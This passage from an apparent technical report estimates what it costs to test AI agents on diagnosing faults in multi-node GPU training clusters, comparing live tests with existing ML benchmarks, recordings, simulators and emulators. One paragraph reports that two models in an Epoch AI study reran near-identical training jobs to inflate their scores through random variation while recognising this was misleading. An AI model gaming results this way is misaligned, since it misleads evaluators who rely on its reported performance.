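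The method is of little use with fast agents. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) reports that a general agent given skills and background knowledge averaged 325 seconds per case, while two specialised agents took 2.3 to 3.5 times as long, or about 12 to 19 minutes. Holding 24 nodes for five minutes costs $96, less than the $192 for ten minutes of health checks.

Releasing the nodes also makes the test favour agents good at reading saved evidence over those good at experimenting. Recording more evidence reduces this problem and takes little processing power. The monitoring tool that Sheinberg and colleagues built used 0.9% of a single processor core. If the agent never gets the cluster back, the test is a full replay, which has a different cost structure.

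### Letting several agents examine one fault

Two agents can read the same logs and query the same running job at once, provided that neither can change anything. They share the start-up, the fault and the reading time, and only the reruns have to be separate:

two agents separately = 2 × 120 = 240 minutes

two agents together = 38 + 45 + 2 × 27 + 10 = 147 minutes

Here everything up to detection takes 38 minutes, the investigation 45, each rerun 27 and the reset 10. Comparing two agents on the standard set would then cost about $847,000 in rent instead of $1,382,000. The actual saving is slightly smaller because the evaluator has to restore the fault between reruns.

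The same method works for repeated trials. Three copies of one agent would take 174 minutes per fault instead of 360, which would cut the rent for the standard set by about $357,000. But all three trials would use the same occurrence of the fault. A network slowdown can show up more clearly in one run than in the next, and removing that variation may make the agent appear more consistent than it is. Using the same occurrence is an advantage when comparing two different agents, because neither gets an easier version.

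Agents with read-only access can't restart the job with probes, which can be the only way to confirm a theory. The evaluator also has to keep agents from reading each other's notes, so that they can't copy answers, and limit how heavily they query the monitoring database, so that they don't slow each other down.

### Stopping early

An agent that solves 45 of the first 50 faults has almost certainly passed a 50% threshold, and running the other 50 will not change the decision. But checking the results every few days and stopping once they look clear makes false alarms more likely, because the usual 95% interval is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. If an agent is exactly at the threshold, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

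Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, solve this with group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The evaluator decides beforehand how many times to look and demands stronger evidence at every look, so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%. They also list several reasons to stop:

- the score is clearly above or below a threshold
- the estimate is precise enough
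- two agents are close enough to count as equal
- a useful difference has become unlikely
- further results would add little precision

Suppose the evaluator checks the results twice, after 50 faults and after 100, to see whether the agent's success rate is above 50%. The standard rule for two checks requires a gap of 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. With the variances assumed earlier, the required gap is 13.2 points at halfway and 9.3 at the end, compared with 8.4 in a test with no early check. If the agent's true success rate is 75%, the test would stop at halfway more than 95% of the time, saving $345,600 in rent each time it did. At 62%, it would stop at halfway about 42% of the time, and at 55% it would nearly always run to the end.

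Two looks also fit Lambda's two-week minimum term. The first 150 episodes take 300 hours, so the evaluator can finish them within that term and then decide whether to pay about $377,000 for another two weeks, though the nodes may no longer be available. AWS allows no cancellations, so stopping early during a four-week reservation there would save tokens and staff time but no rent.

Published savings from early stopping are larger, but they come from larger tests. Arviv and colleagues saved 80% on a collection of 31 image-and-text datasets when they accepted a margin of ±2.5 points. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from AISI that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. In three tests, each with about 200 questions, ten repeats and pass-or-fail scoring, it removed 59 to 84% of the attempts. The saving was smallest for a model that scored around 50%.

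A rule based on precision would save nothing in the standard set, which needs all 300 episodes to reach ±8.4 points. Pilditch warns that savings are smaller when the design is already lean. In his simulations with pass-or-fail scores, the tool's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so its intervals can be too narrow.

Scores with partial credit provide more information per attempt than pass-or-fail scores. Pilditch's tool removed an average of 95% of the attempts with continuous scores, compared with 73% with pass-or-fail scores. An evaluator could grade each diagnosis on several questions, as Clark and colleagues do in SREGym, and might need fewer episodes. But an operator may only care whether the agent named the right cause, and a high average could come from many diagnoses that were only nearly right.

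Stopping early tends to exaggerate how far the agent's score is from the threshold, because lucky runs stop sooner. It also makes the estimate of consistency less precise. With 50 faults, the margin on pass^3 grows from about ±9 to ±13 points. The faults have to come in random order, or a run of easy ones at the start could end the test. The three trials of each fault also have to run either all before or all after the interim check.

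Arviv and colleagues collected at least 100 examples per model before first checking the results, and 100 is the number of faults in the standard set. With only 50, the evaluator should simulate the rule before relying on it. The evaluator could also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the results are checked. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one so that testing can stop after any question. A confidence sequence is better suited to a test that the evaluator can end at any hour than to one on a fixed two-week rental.

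### Choosing faults of middling difficulty

A fault that every agent solves, or that every agent fails to solve, doesn't help show which agent is better. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested a simple way to leave out such tasks by keeping only those on which 30 to 70% of earlier attempts succeeded. On seven agent benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes the saving as 2- to 3.5-fold, much less than the 100- to 200-fold reductions possible with some fixed-question tests.

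The shorter tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones. The rank correlation averaged 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, and was never below 0.87. Random selections of the same size had correlations as low as 0.54. If the median reduction of 58% held for the standard set, 42 faults would remain and testing each new agent would cost about $401,000 less in rent.

The first live test can't benefit from this, because nobody knows yet which faults are of medium difficulty. Ndzomga needed results from five to ten earlier agents, and testing five agents at full price would cost about $3.5 million in rent. An evaluator could estimate difficulty from cheaper tests on a few nodes, but a slow link may be harder to spot among 24 nodes than among 4.

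An agent's score on the selected faults also no longer measures its overall success rate. An agent that solves 95% of easy faults and 5% of hard ones might score 50% on the selection, regardless of the mix of faults on a real cluster. Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from the shortened test. Even rankings are less useful for choosing between two similar agents, because they can correlate highly with the full test's rankings across dozens of agents and still put some of the closest pairs in the wrong order.

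The selection goes out of date as agents improve. If a new agent solves almost all the faults of medium difficulty, the evaluator has already removed the harder ones that could show how much better it is. The method also doesn't suit every test, since one of Ndzomga's benchmarks had only four suitable tasks out of 65. A government institute that wants to know what agents can do at all should keep the hard faults, but a company that compares several agents every month could reasonably drop them.

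### Interruptible nodes and spare clusters

Some providers now offer interruptible nodes inside networked clusters, which removes one objection to using them. Together AI's *GPU Clusters* announcement sets their price at a flat 50% of the on-demand rate. If an interrupted episode has to start again and costs as much as a completed one, the effective price is

effective price = discounted price ÷ chance of finishing

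At $3 per GPU-hour, and with the earlier assumption that each node has a 2% chance of being reclaimed within two hours, a four-node cluster finishes 92% of its episodes, which raises the effective price to $3.25 per GPU-hour. A 24-node cluster finishes 62%, for an effective price of $4.87, and would save about $130,000 on the standard set. With 128 nodes, fewer than 8% of episodes finish and the effective price is almost $40. At this interruption rate, a half-price cluster saves money only below about 34 nodes.

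The discount is most useful for the trial runs on four nodes, where it saves about $17,600 of the $38,400. In the main test, interruptions can bias the results against slow agents, and the warning may be too short to save the evidence. UpCloud gives customers 30 seconds' warning before it takes a server back (*Spot pricing for GPU Servers*, 2026).

Organisations with their own clusters may not be able to use idle time instead, because low average GPU use doesn't mean that 24 nodes are ever free at once. Sheinberg and colleagues studied a university cluster of 319 GPUs in 2024 and found average GPU use of only 29%. Jobs that asked for more than one GPU still waited a median of two days, because users had reserved whole GPUs and left them mostly idle. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster that ran a Japanese medical language model project, likewise found that small jobs often left GPUs idle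 while large ones kept them busy.

Spare nodes can be a better source. In each rack of 18 nodes, Reflection gave 16 to its main job and kept two as spares, which could run less important work. Across the 96 racks in its pretraining run, the spares total 768 GPUs, four times as many as a reference episode needs. But they are spread over many racks, so a test on them would have an unusual network layout. The main job could also reclaim them at any time.

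The cost of using an owned cluster is the value of the work it displaces:

opportunity cost = GPU-hours × share displaced × value per GPU-hour

If a GPU-hour is worth $2.35, the March price for a one-year rental, the standard set costs about $271,000 when the test always displaces other work and $81,000 when it does so only 30% of the time. A lab may prefer to count the delay, which would be just under 19 hours on a 6,144-GPU cluster if the lab could run 32 episodes side by side without their disturbing one another. Outside evaluators rarely have their own cluster to test on, and when a lab tests its own agent on its own cluster, nobody independent has checked the result.

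### Errors in the accounts

Several common mistakes make a live test look cheaper or more informative than it is. The examples in the table use the 24-node standard set.

| Mistake | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the agent's active time | 300 diagnoses of 325 seconds appear to cost $31,200 | The budgeted episode is shorter than the job's start-up |
| Using a single-GPU price | At $0.79, the rent appears to be $91,000 | The quote mentions no network, number of nodes or minimum term |
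| Forgetting failed injections | If one in five fails, the test needs 75 more episodes, or $172,800 | The budgeted episodes exactly equal faults × trials |
| Treating repeats as new faults | The margin appears to be ±5.7 points instead of ±8.4 | The sample size is 300, but the list has only 100 faults |
| Treating an owned cluster as free | The bill omits up to $271,000 of displaced work | The budget has staff and tokens but no GPU time |
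| Adding savings that overlap | Shared reading and released nodes both claim the same 45 minutes | The savings add up to more time than an episode contains |

These mistakes can compound. An evaluator who counts only 325 seconds per episode and prices that time at $0.79 per GPU-hour would budget about $4,100 for a test that costs $691,200 even if nothing goes wrong.

A pilot of ten episodes can catch most cost errors before a full run of 300. The evaluator divides the provider's whole invoice by the number of validly graded episodes. On 24 nodes at $6 and 70% utilisation, the result should be about $3,290 per episode. If it is much higher, too many episodes are failing or the cluster is sitting idle.

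## How the bill compares with the budgets of existing ML research benchmarks

One reference episode uses 384 GPU-hours, probably more than a complete pass through RE-Bench, METR's well-known test of whether AI agents can do machine-learning research. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the limits as eight hours per problem on one to six H100s. A pass therefore takes between 7 × 8 × 1 = 56 and 7 × 8 × 6 = 336 H100-hours. The upper figure is a high estimate because it assumes six GPUs for every problem.

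*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists RE-Bench's hardware as 640 GB of GPU memory, which is eight H100s. This hardware would raise the ceiling to 448 H100-hours. With either ceiling, one attempt at one injected fault on 24 nodes takes about as much GPU time as the most RE-Bench could need for all seven problems. The standard set has 300 such attempts.

### Tests that fit on one GPU

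Most ML research benchmarks give the agent a single GPU. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The agent has up to 24 hours per competition on one A10, a much weaker GPU than an H100. One pass takes up to 75 × 24 = 1,800 A10-hours, and Chan and colleagues normally run three, for a total of up to 5,400.

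The number of GPUs hardly affected GPT-4o's score. It won medals in 8.7% of the competitions with one A10, 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they checked. An evaluator could have saved money by running that agent without GPUs and learned much the same. Evaluators can't save money this way in a live test, because the fault exists only while the cluster is running.

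PaperBench requires an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper gets 12 hours on one A10, for a total of 240 A10-hours. ResearchGym has five tasks from 2025 conference papers, and the agent has to invent a method that beats the published baselines. Each task runs for 12 to 24 hours on one GPU, so running all five three times takes 180 to 360 GPU-hours.

These budgets are small by design. Garikaparthi and colleagues started from 1,387 papers and dropped any whose experiments needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory, partly because other groups struggle to reproduce benchmarks that need eight H100s. That limit also excludes every problem that involves a network between servers.

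*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agent has ten hours on one H100 to improve one of four small models on one of seven tests. Running all 28 combinations takes 280 H100-hours, and the leading agents run the full set three times, for a total of 840 H100-hours each. *TrainExplorer* (2026) used the same limits later that year, so a run took no more GPU time. It reported a score of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study.

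Repeat runs can use most of the budget even in existing ML research benchmarks. *AgentSSL* (2026) tests whether agents can use unlabelled data. Its agents needed 828 GPU-hours in two settings, and running each of their programs with two more random seeds raised the total to 2,484.

Newer benchmarks are similar in size. AutoResearchExam, from Bespoke Labs, has 29 tasks with a 24-hour window for each, and Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a test with 25 challenges of 12 hours each on H100s. With one GPU per task, a pass takes 696 GPU-hours for AutoResearchExam and 300 for FrontierML.

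### Tests that fill a server or more

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine benchmarks and is the only one of them that supports jobs running across several machines. It has 20 tasks, such as filtering training data or designing a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent can send work to servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each, and the number of servers depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 5.1 hours per task. With one server per task, all 20 tasks would take about 820 GPU-hours.

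Agents in InnovatorBench created some faults themselves, although the benchmark doesn't inject any. One agent started a program on a single GPU and, 55 steps later, launched a training job that needed every GPU on the same machine. The job ran out of memory because the agent had lost track of the first program. A live test could include that fault on purpose.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports on one of the largest public experiments with research agents. Eighteen AI models tried to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. Each of the 153 runs had its own node of eight H200s, and the longest lasted more than eight days. One day on such a node uses 192 GPU-hours, half as many as a reference episode. Assuming the runs averaged a day each, the experiment used about 29,400 GPU-hours, a quarter of what the standard set uses.

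Even with one node per run, Prime Intellect could not afford many repeats. It started at least three runs for most models and, after about a day, continued only the best one. At that point, two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps, the same as the gap between second and fourth place in the final ranking.

Prime Intellect mentions several similar but smaller experiments. NanoGPT-Bench gives an agent about 2.7 days on eight H100s, or 518 GPU-hours. METR ran six agents for up to five days with a cap of $10,000 each, including GPUs. OpenAI has reported a version that uses one H100 for less than a day, and Anthropic's internal test runs on a machine without GPUs. The labs have far more hardware than these tests use, so cost alone doesn't explain why they keep them small. One GPU is enough to test how well an agent optimises a small model, but testing whether it can find a slow link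 requires more than one.

### The same hours at late-2026 prices

Benchmark papers tend to use low GPU prices. Rank and colleagues assume $2.50 to $3 per H100-hour, and the cost table in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses $2.50. By the autumn, these prices were too low even for a single GPU, as the median advertised H100 price in October was $3.53 per hour. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a group of agents doing post-training research, uses a similar figure, a median on-demand price of $3.49 for its class of GPU.

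The $2.50 rate is less than half the planning price for a networked cluster, which also covers the fast network and the short rental term. At that rate, the standard set would appear to cost $288,000 instead of $691,200.

The estimated cost depends on the price used, even when the GPU-hours are certain. *AIProver* (2026) reports a mathematics experiment run on two H100s reserved for three days, or 144 GPU-hours, on a shared cluster that doesn't charge in dollars. That reservation would cost $991 at the AWS on-demand price of $6.88 per GPU-hour, or $360 at $2.50.

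The table below assumes hourly rates of $1.50 for an A10 or similar GPU, $3.50 for a larger GPU when the work stays within one server, and $6 for the cluster. It excludes the cost of tokens.

| Test of one agent | Protocol | GPU-hours | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 20 papers × 12 hours, one A10 | 240 | $360 |
| ResearchGym | 5 tasks × 12–24 hours × 3, one small GPU | 180–360 | $270–540 |
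| RE-Bench | 7 problems × 8 hours, 1–6 H100s | 56–336 | $196–1,176 |
| NanoGPT-Bench | 2.7 days, 8 H100s | 518 | $1,814 |
| **Reference episode** | **1 fault × 2 hours, 192 H100s** | **384** | **$2,304** |
| InnovatorBench | 20 tasks × 5.1 hours, one server assumed | 821 | $2,873 |
| PostTrainBench | 28 combinations × 10 hours × 3, one H100 | 840 | $2,940 |
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions × 24 hours × 3, one A10 | 5,400 | $8,100 |
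| **Standard set** | **100 faults × 2 hours × 3, 192 H100s** | **115,200** | **$691,200** |

The standard set is expensive because it uses many nodes at once. It occupies them for 600 hours, a third of the time that one pass of MLE-bench takes. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) takes 4,824 hours per model, with three 12-hour trials on each of 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering and formal mathematics. Holding 24 nodes for that long would cost about $5.6 million.

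The GPUs also do less useful work in a live test. In a reference episode, the cluster waits for the agent for most of the 45-minute investigation. In the research campaign that *Athanor* describes, by contrast, agents were reasoning or running tools for only about 9% of the time and spent most of the rest waiting for training jobs and evaluations. Less than 1% of the GPU-hours were spent idle, waiting for an agent, so a faster agent would barely have changed the cost.

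### When tokens are the main cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has the opposite cost structure, with most of its bill going to tokens. It compares agents across nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 rollouts (single attempts at a task) cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The rent for one reference episode would pay for about 1,250 of them.

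With a bill like HAL's, choosing a cheaper agent can save a lot of money. On one set of web tasks, one agent completed 40% for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. On 24 nodes, where tokens cost about 3% as much as the rent, the same choice barely changes the total.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running all nine models on all nine HAL benchmarks eight times would cost roughly $320,000. That is less than half the rent for testing one agent on the standard set.

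Most of PaperBench's cost is also tokens, even though its agents use a GPU. For each paper, the agent's tokens cost about $400, automated grading costs $66, and 12 hours on an A10 GPU cost $18. A full evaluation costs about $9,500, or about $4,200 with OpenAI's version that grades the code without running it.

The tokens for a single long task can cost as much as renting the cluster for a reference episode. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that one run on one of the largest tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark took the AI 19 days and cost $2,600.

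### Two studies with a few expensive tasks

Some researchers have spent a large budget on very few tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which Epoch AI gave each of two models 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. Neither model had seen a recent paper that contained a good human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for training speed, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, each model's allowance was worth $10,500. That many GPU-hours would cover almost eight reference episodes, but at cluster prices $10,500 would pay for only four.

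Both models used some of that allowance to rerun nearly identical training jobs so that random variation would produce a higher score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would be misleading. An agent on a live cluster could similarly restart a job with an intermittent fault until one run looked healthy. The evaluator should therefore log every rerun and decide in advance which one counts.

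*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study, in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then reviewed the results. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for tokens and a separate allowance for GPUs. The two main runs used hundreds of GPU-hours but less than half of the token credit, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

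The agents were much better at keeping their experiments running. In one run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the problem. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. A missing directory is far easier to find than a slow link among 24 nodes, but since those forecasts were too pessimistic, they are a reason not to assume that agents will fail a live test.

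Neither study could estimate a success rate from so few tasks. Kirgis and colleagues instead read the logs closely and identified the agents' recurring weaknesses, such as giving up on promising ideas after small experiments. Researchers could study the logs from a live test with four or five faults in the same way, for around $10,000 in rent. The test would show how an agent investigates and where it goes wrong, but it could not support a claim that the agent solves, say, 60% of faults.

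### How many live episodes these budgets would buy

With so few episodes, the usual margin of error is unreliable, so it is better to use the Wilson interval. For an agent that solves half of n faults, with one attempt at each, the interval extends to each side by

margin = 1.96 ÷ (2 × √(n + 3.84))

With no episodes, the formula gives ±50 points, which covers the full range from 0 to 100%. The table applies the formula to two rents: $2,304 for a reference episode and $96 for a half-hour episode on four nodes. The budgets include the cost of tokens, except those for RE-Bench and Epoch AI's study.

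| Budget | 24 nodes, 2 hours | Margin, in points | 4 nodes, half an hour | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym, $840 | 0 | ±50 | 8 | ±28 |
| RE-Bench, $1,176 | 0 | ±50 | 12 | ±25 |
| PostTrainBench, $5,190 | 2 | ±41 | 54 | ±13 |
| PaperBench, $9,500 | 4 | ±35 | 98 | ±10 |
| Epoch AI's study, one model, $10,500 | 4 | ±35 | 109 | ±9 |
| MLE-bench, $16,500 | 7 | ±30 | 171 | ±7 |
| HAL, $40,000 | 17 | ±21 | 416 | ±5 |

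None of the budgets for testing a single agent would pay for enough faults on 24 nodes to measure a success rate usefully. PaperBench's budget would pay for four. An agent that solved all four would have a confidence interval starting at 51%, so even a perfect score would barely clear a 50% threshold. HAL's whole budget, which covered nine models, would pay for testing one agent on 17 faults, with a margin of ±21 points, which is enough to tell a very weak agent from a very strong one.

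The same money buys many more episodes on four nodes. PaperBench's budget would pay for 98 short ones, nearly as many as there are faults in the standard set. Similarly, renting four H100 nodes from AWS for two days costs about $8,000 and allows 96 half-hour episodes if no time is lost. Short episodes on four nodes could cover mismatched collectives and frozen processes but would leave out most slowdowns.

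These figures exclude the cost of building the faults. At the earlier estimate of $2,384 each, building 98 faults would cost about $234,000, or 25 times the rent for running them once on four nodes. The budgets of the existing benchmarks also exclude construction, which their makers have already paid for. If one organisation built and published a set of faults, other groups could run the simple ones within their current benchmark budgets.

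### The comparison a lab would make

A lab is more likely to compare the bill with the cost of its training runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of a frontier training run at $50 million to $100 million. The complete 24-node test, including lost time and staff, costs about $1.32 million, or 1.3 to 2.6% of that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1.32 million in less than 18 minutes.

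A lab can afford the test, then, but it also has to decide whether the result is worth the money. One way is to ask how much downtime a better agent would have to prevent in a run like Meta's for Llama 3, with its 419 interruptions on up to 16,384 GPUs. If the whole cluster waits during an interruption, the saving needed is

minutes per interruption = GPU-hours of the test × 60 ÷ (GPUs in the run × interruptions)

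115,200 × 60 ÷ (16,384 × 419) = 1.0

An agent that shortened every interruption by one minute would save as much GPU time in one such run as the standard set uses. To cover the complete bill, it would have to save about five minutes per interruption, if the lab values its own GPU-hours at the one-year contract rate of $2.35.

This calculation favours the test because it assumes that every interruption needs a diagnosis. Many jobs restart automatically, and the cluster loses no time to diagnosis when a restart is enough. If only four of the 419 interruptions had needed an investigation, the agent would have had to save more than eight hours on each to cover the cost of the test. The test also pays off only if it leads the lab to choose a better agent or avoid a bad one. If the chance of changing that choice is one in five, the agent would have to save about 25 minutes per interruption, even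 if every interruption needed a diagnosis.

The size of the training run matters more than any of these assumptions. A larger cluster breaks more often, and each interruption leaves more GPUs idle, so the possible loss grows roughly with the square of the number of GPUs. A company that trains on 24 nodes might have 20 interruptions a year. Its agent would have to save about 30 hours on each one to recover the GPU time spent on the standard set. Such a company would do better to use someone else's results than to commission the test.

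Slowdowns may be a better reason for a large lab to pay for these tests. Tencent's 4,096-GPU job lost as much GPU time to slowdowns as 62 reference episodes use. An agent that halved such losses in ten similar jobs would recover slightly more GPU time than the standard set uses. Restarting a job on the same machines doesn't repair a slow GPU or a faulty link, so someone has to find the fault. A cheap test on four nodes would miss most of these faults.

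## What replayed, emulated and simulated tests cost

In a live test, the evaluator rents the whole cluster again for every attempt at every fault. A stand-in replaces most of that rent with one-off work, so its budget has a different form:

total cost = building + checking + episodes × cost of one more episode

Building a replayed, emulated or simulated test means preparing the faults, their correct diagnoses and any special software. Checking it means running some of the same faults on a live cluster to find out whether agents do about as well in the test as they do live. All rents below assume $6 per GPU-hour and 100% utilisation.

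### Recording each fault once

A replay begins with a real fault on a real cluster. The evaluator starts the job, injects the fault, waits for the alarm, saves the evidence and resets the nodes. The reference episode allows 48 minutes for these phases, so one recording on 24 nodes costs about $922 in rent and 100 recordings cost $92,160. Building each fault costs $2,384, the same as for a live test.

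Storing the recordings costs little. At 3 GB per node per day, 100 recordings would hold about 240 GB of measurements, which Nebius would store on a shared filesystem for $18 a month.

After that, each attempt needs only tokens and a small ordinary server. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, has the closest published prices. It tests agents on 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Each incident is a stored snapshot of alerts, logs and measurements, which the agent searches with ordinary commands. The average cost per task ranged from $0.14 with Gemma 4 31B, which scored 37%, to $5.38 with Claude Opus 4.7, which had the top score of 47%. At those prices, 300 attempts at recorded faults would cost between $42 and $1,614, less than the rent for one live reference episode.

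A large training job could produce much more text than a cloud service. *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced GF-Bench, a collection of 220 labelled runs on two rented A40 GPUs. The communication log of one short run was about 14,000 tokens long. At the same rate per GPU, 192 GPUs would produce 1.3 million tokens, so an agent would have to search the log instead of reading all of it. The earlier rate of $1.60 a minute is safer for planning, and gives $48 for half an hour of reading.

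Shortening the logs in advance lowers that cost but can remove information the model needs. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three labelled examples and asked it to classify runs as normal or abnormal. With the raw logs, it caught 29 of 30 runs that ran out of GPU memory, at about 10 cents a run. A parser that replaced the variable parts of each line with wildcards cut the cost to about 1 cent a run. The model then missed all 30, because the parser had also removed the rank numbers and the logs no longer showed that one rank had never finished.

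### Which recordings are worth making

The cheapest recordings to make may not distinguish good agents from bad ones. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) assembled 474 labelled logs of failed training jobs, 360 of them from faults injected on a single V100 GPU. Its diagnostic program tries 15 text patterns in a fixed order. On the 12 types of failure reproduced on real hardware, the program scored 0.997 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. The patterns work because the logs explicitly name failures such as a missing file or a division by zero, so almost any agent that can search text should solve these cases.

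The V100 could not produce the failures that matter most on a cluster, such as NCCL communication errors, which need at least two ranks. Agarwal and Ekbal used synthetic examples of these errors instead, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that the program detects real ones.

GF-Bench includes real communication between two GPUs, but its 120 faulty runs cover only two faults, each run ten times at each of six settings. They therefore provide far less evidence than 120 unrelated faults would.

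Recording a fault more than once is useful because three attempts at one recording all involve the same occurrence of the fault. Recording each of 100 faults three times would cost another $184,000 in rent.

### Questions a recording cannot answer

The evaluator can run likely probes while the fault is present, such as measuring the connection between two particular nodes, and record the results. Every ten minutes of probing on 24 nodes costs $192 per fault, or $19,200 for 100 faults. But agents will try other probes, and the recording won't contain their results or show whether a repair works.

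The choice of evidence can also favour some agents over others. *DDBench* tested ten models on its 31 hardest bugs, both with only a description of the symptom and with one to three short files of logs, traces or notes on the code. The files raised the average success rate from 31% to 50%, but the gains were uneven. GLM 4.7 rose from 10% to 48%, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from three bugs ahead of GPT 5.4 to one behind. These leads are too small to prove that the order changed, but the uneven gains are a good reason to save all the evidence rather than only the files that seem helpful.

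Recordings that save everything can include clues the evaluator didn't mean to leave. In ITBench-AA, models that investigated for too long tended to name the fault-injection mechanism as the cause, which is scored as a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. An evaluator should remove traces of the injection before giving the recordings to any agent, because every later agent will see the same files.

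### Simulators that calculate timing

A timing simulator calculates how long a training step would take on a cluster that the evaluator doesn't have. *SimAI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Alibaba Cloud uses to plan its clusters. It looks up how long each computation takes on a given type of GPU and simulates the network packet by packet. Building it took more than 10,000 lines of code, but other groups can now use the published version.

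This level of detail makes the simulator slow. An early version took more than 24 hours to simulate one training step of GPT-3 on 128 GPUs, which takes two seconds on the real hardware. Wang and colleagues later made it 23 times faster, which would cut the time to about an hour. At an assumed $0.05 per core-hour, renting a 64-core server for that hour costs about $3.30. Two seconds on 128 real H100s cost $0.43, so simulating the step costs about eight times as much as running it.

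A simulated fault can still be much cheaper than a recorded one. The evaluator avoids start-up time and minimum rental terms, and for a steady slowdown may need to simulate only one healthy step and one slow step. Simulating both steps costs about $6.70 per fault, and any number of agents can use the result.

The drawback is that the simulator outputs only numbers. *ASTRA-sim2.0* (2023) describes a similar simulator that takes computation times as input and reports network behaviour and training speed. Such a simulator does not produce the driver messages or stack traces that an agent would search on a real cluster. The evaluator would have to write them, which requires knowing what a failing network card prints and which other ranks report errors. An agent could then do well by recognising the evaluator's idea of the fault. Timing simulators are better suited to narrower questions, such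 as which slow link would explain a given drop in speed.

Published accuracy figures for ASTRA-sim differ widely:

- *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) found an error of 4.9% for one communication operation with 2 GB messages on 32 accelerators.
- *PCCL* (2026) cites an accuracy of 97% against a cluster of 128 H100s.
- Wang and colleagues measured average errors of 52% on H100s and 75% on A100s for communication within a server, and 530% for an operation with 8 MB messages across 512 A100s.

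Wang and colleagues were comparing ASTRA-sim with their own simulator, so they had a reason to stress ASTRA-sim's weaknesses. Message size probably explains part of the disagreement, since ASTRA-sim simplifies steps in each transfer that matter more when the message is small. An evaluator should therefore check a simulator at the message sizes used by the job in the test. Larger messages also take longer to simulate in detail, and in the most fine-grained mode of *ASTRA-sim 3.0* (2026), running time grows in proportion to the amount of data.

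### Emulators that run the real training code

An emulator lets the training program run as if it had a cluster. *Phantora* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts an ordinary process for every rank and replaces the software that would normally send work to that rank's GPU. It measures each type of computation once on a single real GPU and calculates the communication times. The training framework runs unmodified and prints its usual log, so an agent could read the code, add a log line and restart the job.

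Phantora can emulate one step of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 240 GPUs in a minute, using 32 CPU cores and one GPU. Its running time grows linearly with the number of emulated GPUs at this scale, so a step on 192 GPUs should take about 48 seconds. The server costs $10.20 for two hours, at $0.05 per core-hour and $3.50 an hour for the GPU, and completes about 150 steps in that time. That would cover the 97 healthy steps of AMD's slow job and part of the first slow period. Two hours on 24 real nodes cost 226 times as much.

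Phantora is fast partly because it calculates how data flows share the network, without simulating individual packets. In four-GPU tests, it took about one second per step, while SimAI took one to two minutes. But without packets, Phantora can't simulate retransmissions, which were the main clue to the bad nodes in the AMD case. It might reproduce that job's 20% slowdown correctly but omit the retransmissions needed to trace it to those nodes.

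Phantora has other gaps that matter for fault tests. It treats all GPUs as identical, so an evaluator would have to add code to make one of them slow. The numbers in the emulated GPU memory are meaningless, so evaluators can't use it to test for silent data corruption or training that produces invalid numbers. The training losses in the log are also meaningless, and an agent might reasonably report them as the fault.

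Out-of-memory crashes are a better fit, because Phantora tracks how much GPU memory the job uses. With an earlier version, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a real job and an emulated one ran out of memory at the same batch size. Mismatched collectives are also promising, since an emulated collective starts only when all its ranks are ready, so a mismatch should make the job hang. But Qin and colleagues set out to predict speed and memory use, so an evaluator would have to test whether the hang looks realistic.

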